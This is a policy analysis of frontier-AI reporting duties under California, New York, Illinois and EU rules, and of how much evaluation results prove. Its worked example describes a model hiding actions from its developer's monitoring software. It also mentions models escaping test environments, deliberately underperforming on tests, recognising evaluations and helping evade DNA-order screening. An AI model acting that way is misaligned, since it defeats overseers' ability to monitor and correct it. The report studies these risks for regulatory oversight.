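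The law may even reward the less careful company. If a company promises specific tests in its framework, the attorney general can enforce those promises, but phrases such as "where appropriate" leave very little to enforce. A company's lawyers therefore have an obvious reason to prefer vague wording, although the ban on misleading statements limits how vague the framework can be, and readers can criticise it in public.

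Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), were stricter. One would have required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and a still earlier one would also have required annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators first dropped the audits, then replaced the passage on testing procedures with the broader duty to describe the company's approach. California took up audits again in separate legislation in 2026.

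The final version has a reasonable defence. AEI, comparing the three state laws in October 2026, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. A test written into a 2025 statute might well be useless by now. Yet legislators could have required developers to disclose basic facts about the tests they chose, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and what score would have triggered stronger safeguards. This information would stay useful even as the tests changed.

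Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026, amid alarm about AI systems acting outside their developers' control, he ordered state agencies to develop safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

### From training run to release: an example

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue has already published a framework. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP between March and May 2026, uses it internally for four months, and releases it on 1 October. The company files its confidential summaries at the end of each quarter. In August, staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

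| Date | At the company | What California receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Training starts | Nothing new; the framework is already public |
| About 31 March | Training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing about this model; OES may receive a summary about older ones |
| 1 June | Staff begin using the finished model | Nothing |
| 30 June | First quarterly filing since internal use began | A confidential summary to OES, if the company has assessed the risks of internal use |
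| 10 August | Staff discover the deception | Nothing yet |
| 25 August | The 15-day deadline expires | A confidential incident report to OES by this date |
| 30 September | Next quarterly filing | A confidential summary to OES of any further assessment |
| 1 October | Public release | A public transparency report, by this date |
| 31 December | Next quarterly filing | A confidential summary to OES of any further assessment |
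| From 1 January 2027 | Model in public use | OES's first annual report on incidents goes to the governor and the Legislature, without company names |

The public and most of the state government may not hear of the model until 1 October, seven months after training began. OES could learn of it by the end of June, but only if the company has assessed internal use and mentions the new model in its summary. Biden's executive order would have required the company to report the training run and its security measures while training was still under way.

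Small changes to the example would have changed what California received and when. If the company had chosen to file every six months, in June and December, a summary covering July to September might not have arrived until three months after the release. If thieves had copied the weights in August without causing injury, and the model had deceived nobody, there would have been no incident report. If the company's revenue had been $400 million, California would have received the August incident report and the seven-item notice, but none of the risk summaries.

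### New York and Illinois

Other states went ahead with AI regulation after President Trump warned them against it and while Congress stalled on a federal law (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). New York was next, with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

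Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details of New York's law below come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The details of Illinois's law come mostly from the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

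| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Scope | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
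| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers |
| Receiving agency | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Dougherty (2026) reported that state lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market, so a national developer can hardly avoid them. Its system card should satisfy all three laws with few changes, but its incident team will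 need to meet the shortest deadline. Connecticut has also adopted a law covering frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois makes it harder for developers to delay reporting, but it does not extend reporting to the thefts and break-ins that California's SB 53 misses, because all three states use the same four kinds of critical safety incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if its investigation has barely started. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, and companies can amend them.

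New York and California have nearly identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which might help the attorney general challenge an especially vague framework.

New York's new office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, including on what companies learn after an incident, whereas SB 53 only lets OES write regulations that recognise equivalent federal standards. A New York company needs the office's agreement to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while a Californian one can set its own reasonable schedule. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to pay the cost of running the scheme.

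The New York office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help states without their own reporting laws, and might let officials compare what a company has told different agencies.

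Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Large developers must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial ties to the company, and they may not make payment depend on the findings. Auditors can see the unredacted frameworks and transparency reports, although the company may make them read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes. They report on whether the company substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work.

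Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Under the Senate's text, officials who ask to see the report may still get a redacted version, so a private auditor could know more about the company than the agency that supervises it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors check each company against the company's own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised even if those tests were weak.

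Congress could change what the states receive even if these laws stay in force. Each state lets developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) sets out. In California, this applies to incident reports, and OES could recognise a federal rule that requires developers to send them only to the federal government. New York would still require a copy. Illinois would let a federal scheme replace its wider requirements, but only if that scheme included independent audits.

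## What must developers report to the EU AI Office?

The European Union's AI Act lets officials ask for the evidence behind a transparency report and test a model themselves, neither of which California's SB 53 allows. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

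The Act is binding but contains little detail on how a developer should report risk. Most of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, so what the AI Office receives depends heavily on whether a company has signed the code.

### Two layers of duties

Article 53 applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties. The company must:

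- write technical documentation and keep it up to date, so that the AI Office or a national authority can have it on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, can skip the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

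Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are comparable, which could include the kind of efficient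 model that California's threshold did not cover in 2025.

The bigger problem may be that the threshold will cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the AI Office could have to read many reports about models well behind the frontier.

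### What the AI Office gets without asking

| Information | Who provides it | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Every developer of such a model | Automatically, within two weeks |
| Serious incident reports | Every developer of a model with systemic risk | Automatically |
| Safety framework and Model Report | Signatories of the code's safety chapter, for models with systemic risk | Automatically |
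| Technical documentation under Annex XI | Every developer of a general-purpose model, apart from the open-source exception | Only on request |
| Summary of training content | Every developer of a general-purpose model | The developer publishes it |

Annex XI of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lists what the technical documentation must contain. For any general-purpose model, the developer must give the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and release date. The developer must also explain its main design choices, where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how much computing power and energy the model used.

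For models with systemic risk, the file must also describe the developer's evaluations (including their criteria, metrics and results), any adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

Leading developers rarely publish their models' parameter counts or training compute, so an official would learn things from this file that are not in any system card. But the developer keeps the file until somebody asks for it, so an official who does not suspect a problem with a model may never see it.

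The Act also lets the Commission set common methods for measuring compute and energy use, so that officials can compare and verify the figures. In October 2026, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on energy data in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). A common method for compute would matter more for frontier risk, since the developer's own compute count usually triggers the duties under Article 55.

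### A voluntary code with legal weight

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. The Commission also tells signatories to expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act requires the same of companies that do not sign, but they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not list any such means, so each company has to make its own case.

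About 26 companies signed the code in the first few weeks, as Kroet (2025) reported. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed, and argued in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

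Refusing to sign the Code of Practice affects what officials learn, because the Act itself never mentions a Model Report. For any model above the threshold, Meta must carry out evaluations, keep the Annex XI file and report serious incidents, but it does not clearly have to send the AI Office a full account of the model's risks on release day. The Commission could decide that anything much weaker than a Model Report is inadequate, but it would have to decide this case by case.

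### The safety framework

A signatory of the safety chapter first prepares a Safety and Security Framework. It resembles the framework California requires, but the requirements in the Future of Life Institute's text of the chapter are stricter on several points.

The company must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

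For each of these risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. In the framework, the company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. An official who reads that a company expects to reach its next biological tier within nine months has some time to prepare, whereas a system card usually describes a model already on sale.

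The company must also set out who is responsible for managing risk at each level of its organisation. Because it was unclear how to apply this part of the code, the European Commission published a legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Signatories give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The same deadline applies to every update, which must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them. In California, a company has 30 days to publish a material change and can redact parts of the text.

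At least once a year after release, the company must also assess whether it has followed its framework and record any breaches. This is some of the most useful information a regulator could have, but the code does not require the company to submit the assessment, so the AI Office has to ask for it.

### What goes into a Model Report

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment:

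1. It identifies the risks the model could pose and works out scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk, partly through capability evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation or later improvements in the model.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

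The Model Report is the company's account of this process to the AI Office. It has six main parts:

| Part | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Model description | How it built the model, what the model can do, which versions exist, and how the company has used it, including to develop or oversee other models |
| Risk analysis | The risks it found, its estimates, and a comparison between the model with safeguards and the model fully elicited |
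| Evaluation results | All results relevant to understanding systemic risk, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines |
| Justification for release | Why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, what would undermine the justification, and how the company made its decision |
| Outside evaluation | Any available reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none |
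| Safeguards and plans | Safety and security measures, their limits, and how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |

The model description must also include a specification of how the company intends the model to behave and the model's system prompt, which is the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already started writing such specifications, and that the code makes the practice a commitment.

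The justification for release does the most to fill the gaps in earlier reporting. None of the voluntary schemes required a company to explain how close its model was to a threshold. In a Model Report, the company must describe the safety margin in detail and state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for release would fail. Suppose a company considers its model acceptable because a filter blocks dangerous questions about pathogens. If researchers then publish a reliable way around the filter, the AI Office can point to the company's own reasoning and ask why the model is still on sale.

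The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads them can often tell whether a model scored low because it lacked an ability, refused to answer, or lost its connection to a tool halfway through the task. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering samples, but five can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model behaved deceptively in 5 per cent of runs, there would be a 77 per cent chance that none of the five showed it. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, and should probably do so whenever rare behaviour matters.

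### Standards for the tests

The code sets a standard for testing, which California's SB 53 does not. Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They must also give testers adequate access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days.

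A company that ran only a multiple-choice test over a weekend could comply with SB 53, but it would struggle to defend that test as state of the art under the code.

However, the code does not name particular tests, and it relies on words such as "appropriate" throughout. Two signatories can therefore measure the same biological risk in ways that are hard to compare. This flexibility keeps the code from going out of date, but it means the AI Office needs enough expertise to recognise a weak test that a company presents as a good one.

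Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, who must not depend on the company financially. One of two exceptions covers a company that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible because the field has few qualified testers, but a company that did not want outside evaluators could write a call that few would answer.

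The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, allowing for negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. OpenAI made a similar but looser argument about GPT-4.1 in 2025. A signatory that relies on the exception must justify it to the AI Office in the Model Report.

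After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Those rules can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

### When the report is due and who reads it

A company must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days. It must then immediately send an interim report with its justification for release and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The AI Office might therefore not receive the test results behind that justification until three weeks after release.

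The code does not require a company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so if officials find a serious flaw in the report, people may already be using the model.

A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a near miss or a large increase in the computing power the model can use per question. If a change the company makes to the model calls for an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These updates make the Model Report more useful than a system card that describes a model only at launch.

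Companies may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. American developers that take the classified tests set up under Trump's June 2026 order might need this exception if they are not allowed to share the results with the AI Office.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. Companies do not need to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

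### Serious incidents

The code, unlike Article 55, sets the number of days a company has to report a serious incident. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
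| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The first report describes what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

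The five-day deadline applies to events that California's law does not cover. A signatory would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. It would probably also have to report a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers, if the breach is serious.

It is less clear whether companies that have not signed must report stolen weights. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property, and the definition does not mention stolen weights.

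California does better in one respect, because it requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. The code treats such an event as a near miss, which can require the company to update its Model Report but does not trigger an incident report.

### Powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel developers to cooperate through the AI Office. It has three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as designed to escalate.

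Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a developer must keep, or any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains. Developers can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

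Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, and can evaluate a model only if the information it requested was insufficient to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Officials could use this access to repeat a test from a Model Report and see whether they get the same result, or to run one the company left out.

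Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers suitable safeguards during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Oddly, the clause on compliance in the European Commission's *Article 93* mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. For a failure to manage systemic risk, the Commission would presumably rely on its own evaluation or on its power to restrict the model.

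Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission's draft rules, described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would normally give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

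The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, without weakening the reporting duties for frontier models. The 10²⁵ threshold and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 remain, and the consolidated text published by the Commission marks no changes to the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93. The Omnibus changed the procedure EU bodies use to judge whether a code of practice is adequate.

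### The EU and California compared

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the release report | For signatories: all relevant test results, methods, random samples and a justification for release | For large developers: summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Confidentiality | The AI Office reads the Model Report almost unredacted; the public may get a summary | The state and the public read the same document, with the company's redactions |
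| Power to demand more | The Commission can request documents and further information, with fines for refusal | SB 53 gives OES no such power; the attorney general can sue over a violation |
| Power to test | The AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts | None under SB 53 |

A company can write one safety framework for both the EU code and California's SB 53. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53. The documents that companies write after the framework are much harder to merge because they have different readers.

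The hypothetical company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP between March and May 2026 would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission by around 18 March. The AI Office would have known about the model more than three months before OES could have learned of it from a quarterly summary. On 1 October, the AI Office would have received the Model Report, or an interim version with the rest due by 22 October.

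Between those dates, California might have learned more, because OES would have received a report in August about the model's deception and summaries of any assessments the company had made of the risks from using the model internally. The EU code has no regular filing of this kind for a model not yet on the market. The Act can cover some internal use, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models used for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. But a model that only helps the company's researchers in California would probably not fit that description until its release.

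When a company releases a model, the EU regulator can see far more than the public because the code treats the Model Report as a confidential document for a supervisor. The company can tell the AI Office about a weakness in its safeguards without revealing it to attackers and competitors, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. These protections remove most of the usual reasons for leaving information out of the report.

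California designed its release report for publication, so companies have to write it knowing that attackers and competitors can read it. The state does not receive a fuller version. A security researcher who has tested the model may well understand the report better than the officials responsible for enforcing the law.

The European approach also has a drawback. Academics, journalists and rival developers, who have found many of the known problems in system cards, cannot read the Model Reports. If a company uses a poor test or draws the wrong conclusion from a good one, the AI Office's staff and the experts it appoints will have to catch the mistake. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people for this kind of work.

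## How much does a capability result in a report prove?

An official can catch a poor test or a wrong conclusion only by following the developer's reasoning from a feared event to a decision about release. A statement such as "the model does not reach our threshold for biological risk" comes at the end of seven steps. Readers tend to look at the score, which is only one of them.

| Link | What a reader needs to know | Why the rest depends on it |
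|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who causes the harm, and with what skills, money and time | Helping a beginner and helping an expert are different abilities and need different tests |
| Threshold | The ability that would make the scenario realistic, fixed before testing | Without a threshold, no score is too high |
| Test | The tasks, how many there are, who grades them, and whether the answers could have been in the training data | Written questions cannot settle whether somebody could do the laboratory work |
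| Elicitation effort | The version of the model, its safeguards, its tools, and the number of attempts | A low score may reflect a weak effort |
| Score | Successes, failures and refusals, with a margin of error | A percentage alone hides all of these |
| Comparison group | How experts, beginners or older models did on the same tasks | A score of 40 per cent could be poor or extraordinary |
| Conclusion | What result would have led to the opposite decision | Otherwise the developer could have reached the same conclusion from any result |

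Some thresholds are much easier to apply than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Testers can check whether an attack on a browser works, but people can disagree about how many systems count as "many".

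To apply Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons, a reader has to know how much help a model must give someone with a basic technical background before that help counts as significant. Nobody can test this directly, so developers use substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. They then have to argue that success on the substitutes would carry over to real weapons work.

### What a failure proves

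A successful test proves that a model has a capability, but a failed test proves only that this round of testing did not find it. Simple statistics show how much stronger the evidence from a success can be.

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding on any one attempt. The chance that it fails n attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after 20 failures, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

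(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that failed all 20 attempts could therefore still succeed up to about 14 per cent of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Less than one in a million |

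If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time, testers who make 20 attempts have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. They could then honestly report that the model failed every time, even though an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

The significance of a 5 per cent success rate depends on how easy it is to try again. Software attacks are easy to repeat, and the attacker can see at once whether one has worked. In biology, an attempt can take weeks and use up materials, and a beginner may not be able to tell which step went wrong. A low but nonzero success rate is therefore more worrying in a cyber evaluation than in a biological one.

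The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If testers repeat one prompt 20 times, they learn only how often that prompt works. Someone with a better prompt or better tools may succeed much more often, and repeating the original prompt would not reveal this.

The same caution applies to tests of a model's behaviour. OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The correction is sensible, and officials should apply it to any card that reports no failures. They should also check the number of trials, since zero failures in 2,000 trials is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than zero in 20.

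### What a success proves

A high score can also mislead if a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5. Because the flaws were already public, the models might have read about them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in a browser component. GPT-6 Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. It cannot have memorised those, so they are much better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

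Twenty items is still a small test. A model that solved 10 of them would score 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 27 to 73 per cent. Running each item many times would show how reliably the model solves those 20, but not how it would do on others. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a report gives only the percentage.

Another problem with ExploitBench is that no later model can beat 100 per cent, so it can no longer show whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. On the harder ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 per cent, so the next model can still score measurably higher.

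Developers replace saturated tests, which makes trends harder to follow. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material because recent models had saturated them. It also warned that earlier scores missing from its comparison table were generally not directly comparable with the new ones. OpenAI has good reasons for these changes, but an official who plots two years of its scores without accounting for them will get a misleading graph.

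### How hard the testers tried

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a public test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, show how much elicitation can matter. Willison reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's default software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's software kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on its earlier work. Running the test with OpenAI's software also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

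ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but scores on tests that do can also depend on the software testers build around the model. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a threshold could truthfully report the lower score it got with weaker software, even though a capable attacker would write something better. An official therefore needs to know what the testers built and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

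Refusals make the scores harder still to interpret, because a model may know the answer to a question and decline to give it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which the model refuses 30 and answers 42 correctly. Its score could be any of the following:

- 42 per cent, if the testers count refusals as failures
- 60 per cent, if they leave refusals out
- 72 per cent, if they count refusals as successes

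OpenAI counts them as successes in its biological tests to get what it calls a "conservative upper bound", in a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, leaves them out. Both choices are reasonable, but an official who compared the two sets of results would be comparing different quantities.

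Under OpenAI's method, a model can appear to have lost ability when it has only become more willing to answer. If the next version of the model refused only 10 questions and was no better at the others, its score would fall from 72 to 64 per cent. The method can also produce a false gain, and the article that quotes the passage suggests that this explains the few large gains in GPT-6 Astra's biological results.

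Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that deciding how to count refusals means deciding which mistake to prefer. Counting them as successes risks overstating a model's ability, while counting them as failures risks missing it. She finds OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that the card presents it no differently from a technical choice. For a safety test, overstating ability is surely the better mistake, as long as the report also gives the refusal rate.

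Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a version of the model that does not refuse. SecureBio had such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as versions with some or all of the safeguards switched on. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a reader needs to know which version produced each result. One test measured whether the model would help somebody get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's automatic filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

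The outside test led to a better product, but it also shows how quickly a result can become out of date. SecureBio first got access on 26 October, received the updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It had 15 working days in total, fewer than the 20 the EU code suggests, and only about a week with the updated versions.

Governments need capability results from tests with safeguards off and with safeguards on, clearly labelled. Results with safeguards off show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the filters, and governments need them to judge how well a company must protect the weights. To judge whether the public release is safe, they need to know what an ordinary customer could do with safeguards on.

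### Better than whom?

In SecureBio's assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Experts scored 21.6 per cent, and without that baseline the model's score would look mediocre.

The baseline shows that the model answers these questions much better than specialists do. But for a threshold about helping beginners, an official needs to know whether a beginner with the model could do the work, which the baseline does not show. A better comparison would give two groups of beginners the same laboratory tasks and let only one group use the model. Researchers call the difference between the groups' results uplift.

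*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models helped 153 beginners complete biology tasks. About 5 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that the AI group's success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter lower than the internet group's to more than two and a half times as high.

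The trial is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. But it does not prove that AI doesn't help beginners, since the range includes a large benefit and the trial used models from mid-2025. Trials like this take months to organise and run. By the time one finishes, the developer has usually released a stronger model, so most reports have to rely on quicker tests whose connection to real harm is less certain.

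### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and often look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

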